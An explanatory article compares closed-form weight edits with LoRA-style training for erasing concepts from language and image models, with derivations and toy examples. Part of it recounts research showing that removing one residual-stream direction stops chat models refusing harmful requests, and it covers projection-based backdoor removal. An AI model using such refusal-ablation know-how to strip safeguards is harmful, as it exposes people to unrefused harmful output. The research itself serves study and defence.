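# Closed-form weight edits and LoRA-style fine-tuning: do they differ in principle as ways to remove a concept from a model?

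## What is being compared, and where does the question come from?

Concept erasure means changing a trained neural network so that it no longer produces or uses a given concept. A developer might want an image generator that cannot imitate a particular painter's style, or a language model that does not give long-winded answers. Two common methods are closed-form edits and fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). In a closed-form edit, the developer computes new weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour) directly from a formula. In LoRA fine-tuning, the developer adds a small trainable component to the network and adjusts it in many small steps until the concept no longer appears. Both methods change the network's weights, but researchers disagree about whether they make fundamentally different changes or the same kind of change in two ways. In April 2024, this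 disagreement surfaced in an argument over who had done what first.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A neural network passes vectors, which are lists of numbers, through a series of layers. Most of the arithmetic in a layer is multiplication by a weight matrix W, which turns an input vector x into Wx. The vectors that the network computes along the way are its activations. They vary with the input, while the weights stay the same. Someone who wants to change the model's behaviour can therefore edit the activations every time the model runs, or edit the weights once and save the result.

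Today's language models, and many image generators, are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture as layers connected by a residual stream: the running sum of the embedding (the vector that stands for a word or piece of a word) and the outputs of all the layers so far. Apart from a normalisation step, each layer reads from the stream through one linear map and writes to it by adding the result of another. The stream itself does no processing, and whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Since the stream is a sum of these contributions, anyone who wants to keep something out of it has a definite list of matrices to change.

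The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but its coordinates have no special status. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Anyone searching for concepts therefore has to look at directions in the space, which may involve many coordinates.

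### Concepts as directions

The usual way to find such a direction is to compare averages. For long-windedness, one would average the activations at some layer while the model produces rambling answers (μ₊) and do the same for terse answers (μ₋). The difference, r = μ₊ − μ₋, is a concept direction. For any new activation h, the dot product r · h roughly measures how strongly the concept is present.

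In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues built their vectors this way, averaging the differences between paired examples of a behaviour and its opposite. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) contrasted the activations on pairs of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". Both groups then added the vector to the activations while the model ran, a technique they call steering. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used vectors of the same general kind to raise or suppress a language model's tendency to write about dogs.

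The underlying assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a 2022 paper by Elhage and co-workers popularised it as the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. This wording does not define what counts as a feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which directions are the best description of every concept, from a weaker one, in which they adequately describe only some concepts. Steering experiments support the weaker version. Because substantial evidence also shows that single directions describe some representations badly, the review treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation.

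Even when a concept has a direction, an estimate of that direction can include other features. Models store many features in overlapping directions (superposition), and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction computed from a limited set of contrasting examples can pick up whatever else those examples have in common. If the long-winded examples were also the polite ones, a vector for long-windedness would partly be a vector for politeness. Any edit that starts from a direction removes whatever else the vector contains along with the concept.

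### Rank and gradient training

Any change to a weight matrix, however someone arrived at it, amounts to adding an update ΔW, so that the new matrix is W + ΔW. The rank of the update is the number of independent directions in which it can change the output. The simplest case is rank one, where the update is a column vector u multiplied by a row vector vᵀ. The new output is then

(W + uvᵀ)x = Wx + (v · x)u

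The update changes the output only along u, by an amount that depends on how much of v the input contains. Low-rank updates also take few numbers to describe. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but two vectors of length 4,096, or 8,192 numbers in total, fully specify a rank-one update to it.

LoRA uses this to reduce how many numbers it has to train. The developer freezes W and adds an update BA, where B and A are thin matrices. With rank 8, in the example above, they hold 65,536 numbers between them. Gradient training sets these numbers by reducing a loss, a single number that measures how far the model is from doing what the developer wants. The training program runs the model forwards on some examples, then works backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient, which is how the loss would respond to a small change in each trainable number. It shifts all of them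 slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. A closed-form edit doesn't use this loop to set the weights it changes, but it may still need forward runs of the model, for instance to collect the averages that define a concept direction.

The rank of a weight update does not indicate whether it came from a formula or from training, since either can produce a rank-one update.

### The exchange of spring 2024

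In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum on 27 April 2024, Andy Arditi and other interpretability researchers reported that chat models' refusal of harmful requests depends on one direction in the residual stream. The models stopped refusing when the group erased that direction, and refused even harmless requests when the group added it. The conference version, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reports the pattern in 13 open models of up to 72 billion parameters. The group also made the erasure permanent with a projection edit, which they describe as a rank-one weight edit. This closed-form change stops the matrices that feed the residual stream from writing anything along the chosen direction.

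The objection came from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the last author on the *Representation Engineering* paper. He comments on the forum as Dan H, and the address of his profile on the sister site LessWrong includes his full name. He first passed on two messages from Andy Zou, the paper's lead author. Zou argued that the paper's section on harmfulness already showed the result, and that projecting a direction out is only one instance of adding a multiple of a vector to the activations. Hendrycks added that his team had tried projection and had not found it worth the complication.

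Zou's description of projection is accurate but incomplete. Projection removes r from an activation by adding a multiple of r, and that multiple changes with every activation because it has to cancel exactly the amount of r present. Ordinary steering adds the same amount each time.

Arditi replied that the request for a citation was reasonable and that the group was at fault for leaving it out. The group added a section on related work but continued to dispute that the two results were the same.

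Nina Rimsky, who now goes by Nina Panickssery, listed what she thought the post added to the *Representation Engineering* paper and to her own earlier experiments. She noted that she was not a member of the group, though she had supervised an earlier project from which the work grew, so neither she nor Hendrycks was wholly disinterested. The last item on her list was a way of turning the intervention into a weight edit. Hendrycks, posting as Dan H, responded to the list point by point. He answered that item with "We do weight editing in the RepE paper" and added that this was why the name refers to representations and not to activations.

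Rimsky went back to the paper and replied that she could not find the kind of editing she had in mind. She meant starting from a direction already found in the activations and "changing the weights without optimization such that they cannot write to that direction". The paper's method for changing weights, LoRRA (low-rank representation adaptation), fine-tunes the model to change its representations, which she considered different. In a later comment under another post, Dan H restated his position that activations are one thing a researcher can modify, that many of the best-performing methods, such as LoRRA, modify the weights, and that the word "representations" covers both.

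The paper partly supports both views. Zou and colleagues say that their methods can act on weights or activations, and LoRRA trains low-rank adapters that can be merged into the model afterwards, which changes its weights. The paper also includes projection, but defines and uses it as an operation on activations, for example to remove a direction for utility (how good or bad a situation is) and measure how much accuracy the model loses. For a lasting change to the weights, it offers training. A later survey, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), in effect keeps both views. It groups LoRRA and the projection edit together as ways of controlling a model through its weights, then separates training the weights from editing them directly without training.

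### An earlier version of the argument

People were already suggesting in 2023 that the distinction might not matter much. Alexander Turner and co-workers had presented steering by vector addition on the forum as a new way of interacting with language models, and had stressed that they found their vectors without optimisation. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, commenting as jsteinhardt, considered this a variation on a familiar idea. He argued that one can learn a direction or obtain it by averaging, and that averaging is more or less the same as one step of gradient descent. He added that one can apply the direction to activations or to weights, and that what works for one usually works for the other. He credited Hendrycks with asking why the choice between fine-tuning and averaging should matter, and whether anyone had tested it.

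A simple case confirms the remark about gradient descent. Suppose someone uses logistic regression, a standard classification method, to train a direction w to tell rambling answers from terse ones, with equal numbers of each and with w starting at zero. Every example then contributes to the first step with equal weight, so that step moves w by a multiple of μ₊ − μ₋, the difference in averages. From the second step on, examples that w already classifies well count for less, and w generally turns away from that difference.

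An experiment by Zou and colleagues on a 13-billion-parameter chat model shows how much this turning away can matter. They extracted directions for utility by several methods. The direction from logistic regression was the most accurate at distinguishing better situations from worse ones, yet strengthening or suppressing it hardly changed the model's behaviour. The plain difference in averages did best overall across their tests. Steinhardt's equivalence therefore holds for the first step but can fail for the final result, at least when that result is a direction. A weight edit involves further choices, and the same comparison has to be made again there.

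### Five meanings of "in principle"

Rimsky's definition contains more than one condition. "Without optimization" describes how someone finds the new weights, while "cannot write to that direction" describes the weights after the edit. An edit could meet either condition without the other. Hendrycks's reply was about a third matter, which part of the model changes. The question of whether closed-form edits and LoRA training differ in principle includes at least five separate questions, which may have different answers.

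1. Which changed weights can each method reach? Starting from the same W, a method can produce certain new matrices and no others. An adapter of rank 8, for instance, cannot produce an update of rank 9. If an adapter can express the very update that a formula gives, nobody could tell from the finished matrix which of the two had produced it.

2. What objective does each method serve? A local objective concerns the inputs and outputs of one layer, such as keeping a matrix from writing along r. An end-to-end objective concerns what the whole model finally produces, such as shorter answers. Training does not settle the matter by itself, since LoRRA's loss applies to activations inside the model.

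3. What information does each method use? An edit might draw on average activations, on the name of the concept, or on examples of what the model should do instead. Gradients can add information about how the later layers will respond to a change. Two methods may part ways simply because one had more to go on, and a fair comparison has to control for that.

4. How is the answer computed? The average of a set of numbers is also the number with the smallest total squared distance from them. One can find it by adding up and dividing, or by starting anywhere and moving downhill in small steps, and the result is the same. For weight edits, the question is when a formula and a training run aimed at the same objective agree in this way, and when they come apart.

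5. What is guaranteed about the result? Algebra can sometimes establish a property of a matrix for every possible input. A test score covers the inputs that someone tried. A proof about one matrix, on the other hand, may leave open whether the model as a whole can still produce the concept by another route.

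## How can weights be edited without training?

A developer can edit a weight matrix without training when the goal is simple enough to solve by algebra. This section describes three such closed-form edits. The projection edit removes the part of a matrix's output that lies along a concept direction. The least-squares edit, common in work on image generators, gives chosen words new outputs and is designed to leave the outputs for other words unchanged. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, removes the information a linear classifier could use to detect a concept in a set of activations.

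### The projection edit

The concept direction for long-windedness was the difference in averages, δ = μ₊ − μ₋. The developer first divides δ by its length to get r, a vector of length one that points the same way. Because r has length one, r · h is the component of an activation h along r, and subtracting (r · h)r from h leaves a vector with no component along r.

The same subtraction works on a matrix. If W writes to the residual stream, an input x makes it add Wx. Removing r from that output gives

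Wx − r(rᵀWx) = (W − rrᵀW)x

so the developer can replace W with

W′ = W − rrᵀW

and never has to do the subtraction while the model runs. A small example shows the arithmetic. Let W = [[2, 0], [0, 1]], written row by row, and r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Then:

- rᵀW = (0.6 × 2, 0.8 × 1) = (1.2, 0.8)
- rrᵀW = [[0.72, 0.48], [0.96, 0.64]]
- W′ = [[1.28, −0.48], [−0.96, 0.36]]

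We can check the result by multiplying W′ on the left by rᵀ. The first column gives 0.6 × 1.28 − 0.8 × 0.96 = 0 and the second gives −0.6 × 0.48 + 0.8 × 0.36 = 0. So rᵀW′ = 0, and no input can make W′ produce an output with a component along r.

The edit keeps the part of the output that is perpendicular to r. For the input (1, 1), the old matrix gives (2, 1), which has 2 units along r and 1 unit along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). The new matrix gives (0.8, −0.6), which is only the perpendicular part. The edit is irreversible in the sense that nobody could recover W from W′ and r alone. It removes one of the two output dimensions in this example, but a matrix with 4,096 output dimensions would also lose only one.

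Projection sets the amount of r to zero, which may not be a normal amount. If activations average 8 units along r for rambling answers and 5 for terse ones, the edit changes both averages to 0, a level neither group had before. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) deals with this by adjusting the direction. The paper uses projection to remove backdoors, which are behaviours planted in a model by an attacker and set off by a trigger phrase. It takes the difference in averages and subtracts the part that lies along the average activation for ordinary, untriggered text. Ordinary text then already averages zero along the remaining direction, so projecting that direction out doesn't change the average activation for ordinary text.

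### When the edit matches removal at run time

Researchers often test a direction by removing it from the activations while the model runs, and only then edit the weights. A short proof in an appendix to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* establishes when the two are equivalent. Let h be the residual stream just before a matrix W adds its output Wx. Removing r from the sum gives

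(h + Wx) − rrᵀ(h + Wx) = (h − rrᵀh) + W′x

If h has no component along r, the bracketed term equals h and the result is h + W′x, which is exactly what the edited model computes. The same argument applies at each later layer, provided that everything written to the stream before it also has no component along r. The developer therefore has to edit every matrix that writes to the stream, starting with the embedding matrix, which supplies the stream's first contents.

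The equivalence fails if any matrix or bias that writes to the stream is left unedited. An unedited embedding matrix can put a component along r into the stream at the start. Run-time removal would clear it, but the edited layers only avoid adding more. Unedited biases, the constant vectors that some layers add to their output, cause the same problem. In the example above, a bias of (1, 0) would add 0.6 units along r every time the layer ran, whatever the input. Applying the same formula to the bias gives b − r(r · b) = (0.64, −0.48), which has no component along r.

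Normalisation can break the proof, depending on where it is applied. Most language models normalise a layer's input, which doesn't affect the proof because the layer's output still goes straight into the stream. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1 follows this usual order, but that the OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 models normalise the output of each attention and feed-forward component before adding it to the stream. This normalisation divides the whole vector by one number, then multiplies each coordinate by its own trained gain. The division leaves a clean vector clean, but the gains can bring the direction back. If the gains are 1 and 2, the clean output (0.8, −0.6) becomes (0.8, −1.2) up to scale, and its dot product with r is −0.48. In such a model, rᵀW′ = 0 still holds but no longer keeps r out of the stream.

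A developer may also edit only some of the matrices. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows that this differs from projecting the whole stream. Khemais edits the input side of a matrix, replacing W with W − Wuuᵀ for a unit vector u, so the component's output no longer depends on the part of its input along u. The component's contribution to the stream loses exactly one term, (u · x)Wu, while other components' contributions keep whatever they have along Wu. Projecting the stream would have removed that direction from them too. A projection edit to one layer can therefore be exact and still leave much of the concept direction in the model.

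### Protecting other directions

A concept direction usually overlaps with directions that the developer wants to keep. Kim and colleagues found that their backdoor directions overlapped with several directions involved in refusing harmful requests, so that plain projection made the model less safe. They therefore added a second condition. Call the unwanted direction b, and put the directions to protect, at right angles to each other and each of length one, into the columns of a matrix R. The new matrix has to satisfy

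bᵀW′ = 0 and RᵀW′ = RᵀW

Kim and colleagues first remove from b everything that lies in the protected subspace, which leaves u = b − RRᵀb. The smallest change to W that meets both conditions is then

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/(u · u)

In the earlier example, with b = (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) as the direction to protect, u is (0, 0.8) and W′ is [[2, 0], [−1.5, 0]]. The first row is unchanged, which satisfies the second condition, and 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0, which satisfies the first. Protecting (1, 0) makes the update 1.25 times as large as that of the plain projection. This factor is one divided by the length of u, so it grows as b gets closer to the protected directions. If b lies entirely in their span, u is zero and no solution exists unless W's output already had no component along b.

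Kim and colleagues' results fit this. Their method was least effective against backdoors whose planted response was itself a refusal, and in the worst case 15.5% of triggered prompts still produced the refusal. For a different backdoor on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, removing the direction without protection raised the rate of harmful responses by 14.0 percentage points. Protecting four directions and applying a further correction reduced the increase to 5.8 points.

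The correction was necessary because the second condition applies to a matrix, while the aim was to preserve activations. Editing an earlier layer changes the inputs to later layers, so even the protected part of their output can drift. Kim and colleagues edit the layers in order, recompute the activations after each edit, and use a regression to cancel the drift. The regression also has a closed-form solution, but because it is fitted to a sample of prompts, it reduces the drift without necessarily eliminating it.

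### The least-squares edit

Developers can also edit the weights of image generators. Most of these are diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into a picture step by step, guided by the prompt. A text encoder first converts the prompt into embeddings, which influence the image through the cross-attention layers. These layers multiply each embedding c by one matrix to get a key, which determines which parts of the image the word affects, and by another to get a value, which determines what the word contributes there. Editing these two matrices can therefore change how a word affects the image without changing the text encoder.

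Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, introduced, does this with two lists. List E holds the embeddings of concepts to erase and list P those of concepts to preserve. Each concept in E also gets a replacement. For an artist's style, Gandikota and colleagues use the word "art". *SPEED* (2025), a later method of the same family, gives the example of mapping "Snoopy" to "Dog". If c* is the embedding of the replacement, the target output is v* = W_old c*, which is what the original matrix produces for it. UCE then chooses the W that minimises

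Σ over E of ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ over P of ‖Wcⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

The first sum penalises the distance between the new matrix's output for an unwanted concept and the output for the replacement. The second penalises any change in the output for a concept on the preserve list.

This expression is quadratic in W, so it has the shape of a bowl, and its lowest point is where the derivative is zero. Setting the derivative to zero and dropping a factor of 2 gives

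Σ over E of (Wcᵢ − vᵢ*)cᵢᵀ + Σ over P of (Wcⱼ − W_old cⱼ)cⱼᵀ = 0

All the terms that contain W go on the left, where W multiplies the matrix A = Σ over E of cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ over P of cⱼcⱼᵀ. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of A yields the formula of Gandikota and colleagues:

W = (Σ over E of vᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σ over P of W_old cⱼcⱼᵀ) A⁻¹

Subtracting W_old makes it easier to interpret. Since vᵢ* = W_old cᵢ*, the change is

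ΔW = W_old (Σ over E of (cᵢ* − cᵢ)cᵢᵀ) A⁻¹

The factor cᵢ* − cᵢ is the shift from the unwanted concept to its replacement. The factor cᵢᵀA⁻¹ controls how strongly each word triggers that shift, and A⁻¹ weakens the shift for inputs that resemble the preserved concepts. The update has rank one when only one concept is erased.

A toy case with two-dimensional embeddings shows how an edit can damage a concept left off the preserve list. Let "dog" be (0, 1), "cartoon" (1, 0) and "Snoopy" their sum, (1, 1), and let W_old again be [[2, 0], [0, 1]]. If the developer maps "Snoopy" to "dog" and preserves only "dog", the formula gives W = [[0, 0], [0, 1]]. "Snoopy" and "dog" now both produce (0, 1), as intended. But "cartoon", which used to produce (2, 0), now produces (0, 0), because the objective had no term for it.

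If "cartoon" is added to the preserve list, no matrix can satisfy all three constraints, because a matrix that leaves "dog" and "cartoon" unchanged must also leave their sum unchanged. The formula returns W = [[4/3, −2/3], [0, 1]], for which each of the three words misses its target by two-thirds of a unit. "Snoopy" has moved only two-thirds of the way to "dog", and "dog" and "cartoon" have shifted too. Least squares minimizes the total squared error, which does not guarantee that the concept is removed.

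Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so an edit can satisfy many demands before they conflict. Gandikota and colleagues could erase the styles of 100 artists at once with little damage, but erasing 500 degraded images in general, even with preservation terms. When the lists are short, E and P together may not span the embedding space, in which case A has no inverse. UCE therefore adds every coordinate direction to the preserve list. *Empty SPACE* (2026) writes this as a third term in the objective, which keeps W close to W_old and ensures that the inverse exists. If the term has weight λ and nothing else is on the preserve list, a single concept moves only a fraction ‖c‖²/(‖c‖² + λ) of the way to its replacement. With ‖c‖² = 1 and λ = 0.1, that is about 91%.

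UCE reduces to TIME, an earlier method for image models, when it uses only this general term instead of a preserve list. Gandikota and colleagues also relate UCE to MEMIT, a method for editing facts in language models. The derivation does not depend on diffusion, and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE works for any architecture whose cross-attention uses linear projections.

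*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps the erase and preserve terms but requires the new matrix to be PW_old, where P is orthogonal. P can rotate or reflect the outputs but can't stretch or flatten them. The aim is to preserve the angles between concepts, which image quality seems to depend on. The best P still has a closed form. Unlike a projection, an orthogonal matrix always has an inverse, so the edit redirects the concept without destroying any information in the matrix, and anyone who knew P could restore the original weights exactly.

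### LEACE and linear classifiers

A projection edit depends on the choice of r, and nothing so far shows that the difference in averages is the right choice. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, provide an argument for it. They asked what has to be true of a set of labelled vectors for linear classifiers to learn nothing about the labels. For rambling and terse answers, they proved that the following conditions are equivalent:

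- No linear predictor achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess, whichever convex loss is used to score it.
- Both groups have the same average activation.
- Every coordinate of the activations has zero covariance with the label.

The usual training losses for classifiers, such as cross-entropy, are convex, meaning that their graphs never bend downwards. With a convex loss, the average loss over a group of predictions is at least as high as the loss for the average prediction. A linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average activation, so its loss is at least as high as it would be if every activation in the group were replaced by that average. If the two groups have the same average activation, this replacement would make the predictor give both groups the same output, so the predictor can do no better than a constant guess.

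Projecting out the difference in averages makes the averages coincide, so the plain projection already meets the condition for the activations from which the developer computed it. Belrose and colleagues point out that several earlier methods had this property although their inventors had not proved it. LEACE adds a second requirement. Of all affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that meet the condition, it picks the one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance. For two groups the plain projection can be written

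h′ = h − δ (δᵀh)/(δᵀδ)

and LEACE becomes

h′ = h − δ (δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ))/(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

where μ is the overall average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. Both maps subtract a multiple of δ and differ only in the multiple. Because LEACE measures from μ, it moves activations towards their usual level and not towards zero. The factor Σ⁻¹ takes account of correlations between coordinates, much as A⁻¹ does in UCE.

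An example from the paper shows the benefit. Four data points, (1, 2), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, −2), have the labels 1, −1, 1 and −1, so the second coordinate is always the first plus the label. The group averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so plain projection sets the second coordinate to 0, and the average squared change is 2. LEACE replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first, which gives (1, 1) twice and (−1, −1) twice. This removes the label just as completely, but the average squared change is only 1, because LEACE uses the first coordinate to restore the part of the second that is unrelated to the label.

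This difference matters in real models. Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the input to every layer of several language models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, LEACE raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An orthogonal projection, the counterpart of the plain projection for concepts with many classes, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than guessing words by their frequency alone. Erasing random directions instead had no visible effect. However, LEACE's map can lengthen vectors. In some early runs the activations grew without limit, so the group had to blend LEACE with the orthogonal projection.

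LEACE edits activations, but its edit can sometimes be merged into the weights. It replaces an activation h with Ph + b. If the model next multiplies by a matrix W, the result is W(Ph + b) = (WP)h + Wb, so the developer can replace W with WP and add Wb to the bias. This is possible in the language-model experiment, where the erasers sit directly after normalisation at the input to a layer. The merged edit prevents a layer from using the concept in its input, whereas the projection edit prevents a layer from adding the concept to its output.

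According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a later method called SPLINCE erases the concept under the same condition as LEACE but also preserves the covariance between the activations and the label for another task. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) expresses both methods as constraints on covariances. For an image model, Upman et al. (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, compute a direction for the unwanted concept relative to the covariance of the concepts to be kept, but they apply it while the model runs rather than editing the weights.

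The theorem is narrower than the phrase "no linear classifier" suggests. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a linear score can still help rank examples when both groups have the same average. Suppose nine in ten rambling answers score 1 and the tenth scores −9, while nine in ten terse answers score −1 and the tenth scores 9. Both groups average zero, yet a randomly chosen rambling answer outscores a randomly chosen terse one 81% of the time, and a cut-off at zero sorts 90% of the answers correctly. Training a classifier on this score with a convex loss would not find that cut-off, because ignoring the score gives the lowest loss. The theorem does not rule out the cut-off, however, because accuracy is not a convex loss.

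### What the guarantees leave out

Two groups can have the same average but be distributed differently. If terse answers all sit at 0 along some direction and rambling answers are split equally between −3 and 3, both groups average 0, but a rule that uses the distance from zero separates them perfectly. Neural networks can compute such rules. Belrose and colleagues acknowledged this limit and conjectured that nobody can make a concept undetectable by every nonlinear method without doing damage, unless they know in detail how the data arose.

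Even the data used to compute a projection can retain traces of the labels. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (Johansson, 2024) explains how this happens when the projection removes the difference between two groups' averages. The averages then coincide, so leaving out one example shifts its own group's average away from it and makes the other group's average the closer one. As a result, examples tend to sit near members of the opposite group. Johansson found the same pattern in experiments with iterative nullspace projection, a related method that repeatedly trains a linear classifier to detect the concept and projects out the direction the classifier uses. In some cases, grouping dissimilar examples together recovered the original labels completely, especially when the vectors had many more dimensions than there were examples. This is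 a serious problem for publishing the transformed data, but it matters less for an edited model, which mostly processes text that wasn't used to compute the edit.

In a deep network, other layers may also carry the concept. Editing earlier layers changes the activations in later ones, so a direction computed from the original model may no longer be the difference in averages. Belrose and colleagues therefore fitted LEACE one layer at a time, using activations that had already passed through the earlier erasers, and warned that fitting all layers on the original model might not erase the concept fully. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that projecting a concept direction out of the residual stream at one layer reduced the separation between examples with and without the concept by 66.3% on average, leaving about a third of it, counting only cases where the projection had some effect.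 Removing random directions had almost no effect, which shows that the concept direction was the right one to remove.

Later layers can compensate for an edit. Khemais cites earlier work on the Hydra effect, in which researchers disabled an attention layer in a language model and found that later layers changed their behaviour and partly made up for it. His own analysis shows that editing an attention head also changes the input to the feed-forward component in the same layer, so the head's contribution is rarely the only thing that changes.

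None of the three formulas contains a term for the behaviour itself. The projection edit uses a direction, and a model might give long-winded answers for reasons that the direction does not capture. UCE uses a list of embeddings, and a prompt that describes Snoopy without naming him may have embeddings that are not on the list. The layers that draw the dog are unchanged, so the model might still draw him. LEACE uses labels and covariances, which would be the same whether the model used the concept constantly or never. The developer therefore has to test whether the model still rambles or draws Snoopy.

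Some researchers have returned to training to get a stronger guarantee. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) wanted to match the two groups' entire distributions, not only their averages. They knew of no formula for the best projection for this, so they learned it by gradient descent. In one version, they first apply a form of LEACE, because approximately matching the distributions does not ensure equal averages, and then train a second projection on what is left.

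## How does LoRA-style training remove a concept?

Gradient training needs a loss that changes smoothly with the weights, but it doesn't need a formula for the new weights. A developer can therefore train toward almost any goal, including changes in what the finished model writes or draws. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, describe their method as agnostic to the training objective, so what an adapter removes, and how thoroughly, depends mainly on its training loss.

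### The adapter

LoRA keeps W frozen and trains only the update BA. At rank r, A has r rows and B has r columns. A takes the dot product of an input x with each of its rows, and B turns these r numbers into a change in the output. The rows of A therefore determine which inputs the adapter responds to, and the columns of B determine the directions in which it can change the output. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 trainable numbers, about 0.05% of the number of entries in W. A rank-16 adapter has 131,072, or about 0.8%.

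Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. BA is then zero, and the model behaves exactly as it did before. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole matrix W + BA. The gradient for B is GAᵀ and the gradient for A is BᵀG, which is zero as long as B is. The first step therefore changes only B. In plain gradient descent with step size s, it changes the matrix by

−s G AᵀA

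whereas training W directly would have changed it by −sG. The adapter takes the same step, but filtered through the rows of A, so an input with no component along those rows gets no change at all. From the second step onwards A moves too, and its rows can turn towards the inputs that matter for the loss.

After training, the developer can compute W + BA once and store the result, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. Anyone who has B and A can also subtract BA and recover W. Hu and colleagues list this as an advantage because it lets one model switch between many adapters. But a developer who wants to erase a concept has a reason to publish only the merged weights, since a user who receives the adapter separately can leave it out.

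LoRA restricts weight changes to low rank because Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the changes needed to adapt a model have a low "intrinsic rank". They found that rank one or two could be enough for GPT-3, whose matrices are up to 12,288 wide. But they trained models on new tasks and did not test whether a low-rank change is also enough to remove a concept.

### LoRRA: training towards a shifted activation

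LoRRA, the method discussed in the 2024 exchange, sets a target for a language model's activations. One round of training to make a model less long-winded would go as follows.

1. Take any question and answer from a general dataset and write the prompt in three versions: a plain one, one that asks for a terse answer and one that asks for a rambling answer. The same answer text follows each of them.
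2. Run the original model on the terse and rambling versions and subtract the second set of activations from the first, at chosen layers. The result is a contrast vector v.
3. Run the original model on the plain version, which gives an activation h, and set the target to h + αv, where α controls the strength.
4. Run the model with its adapters on the plain version, and measure how far its activations are from the target at each position in the answer.
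5. Adjust B and A to reduce that distance.

The contrast vector v closely resembles the direction that a projection edit uses. Averaged over many examples, v is the average terse activation minus the average rambling one, which is the concept direction with its sign reversed. The two methods can therefore start from nearly the same information. The projection edit then fixes one direction and sets the component along it to zero, while LoRRA computes a new vector for each example and trains the model to shift its activations by α times that vector. Suppose again that activations average 8 units along the concept direction for rambling answers and 5 for terse ones, and that a plain prompt gives 7. With α = 5, the value that Zou and colleagues used to make models more honest, LoRRA's target is 7 + 5 × (5 − 8) = −8. Projection would give 0. Both values lie outside the range from 5 to 8, but LoRRA's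 is much further out.

LoRRA needs no labelled data or examples of good answers. Zou and colleagues used an ordinary instruction dataset and a pair of contrasting instructions. They trained for 40 to 80 steps with 16 examples each, so they used at most 1,280 examples. They attached rank-8 adapters to two of the attention matrices in several layers.

The objective is closer to local than to end-to-end, because the loss depends on activations at certain layers rather than on the model's final text. But gradients flow back from those layers through everything between them and the adapters, so each adapter can adjust to changes in the others, whereas the projection formula treats each matrix separately.

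Training the adapter to match target activations changed the model's behaviour on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat common misconceptions. LoRRA raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 31.0% to 42.3%. Adding the contrast vectors directly while the model ran raised it to 47.9%, but took more than three times as much computation because the contrasting prompts had to run for every input. The adapter learned to approximate that intervention but lost some of its effect.

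Zou and colleagues also trained adapters to reduce a tendency, which is closer to erasure. In 30 test games, an adapter trained against power-seeking and immoral conduct lowered the same model's power score from 106.2 to 100.0 and its immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5, so both tendencies weakened but remained. The model's game reward hardly changed. In the honesty experiment, the group again did not use the loss to decide when to stop training, and kept the adapter version that did best on a separate set of questions.

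### ESD: training away from a visual concept

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced, sets its target at the output of an image generator. At each step a diffusion model looks at a partly finished picture x and predicts the noise still in it. It can do this with a prompt c, which gives ε(x, c), or without one, which gives ε(x). The difference ε(x, c) − ε(x) is the prompt's influence on that step. Image generators normally multiply this difference by a number greater than one, so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. This is called classifier-free guidance. ESD reverses the sign and trains the model to predict

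ε*(x) − η[ε*(x, c) − ε*(x)]

when it receives the prompt c. The asterisk marks a frozen copy of the original model, and η sets the strength. Suppose that for one coordinate of the prediction the frozen copy gives 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with "Van Gogh". With η = 1 the target is −0.1, which is as far below 0.2 as the original prediction was above it. With η = 0 the target would be 0.2, and the name would have no effect.

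This target comes from a statement about probabilities. Gandikota and colleagues want each image to become less likely the more strongly the model associates it with the concept:

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c | x)^η

By Bayes' rule, P(c | x) is proportional to P(x | c)/P(x). Substituting this, taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to the image gives

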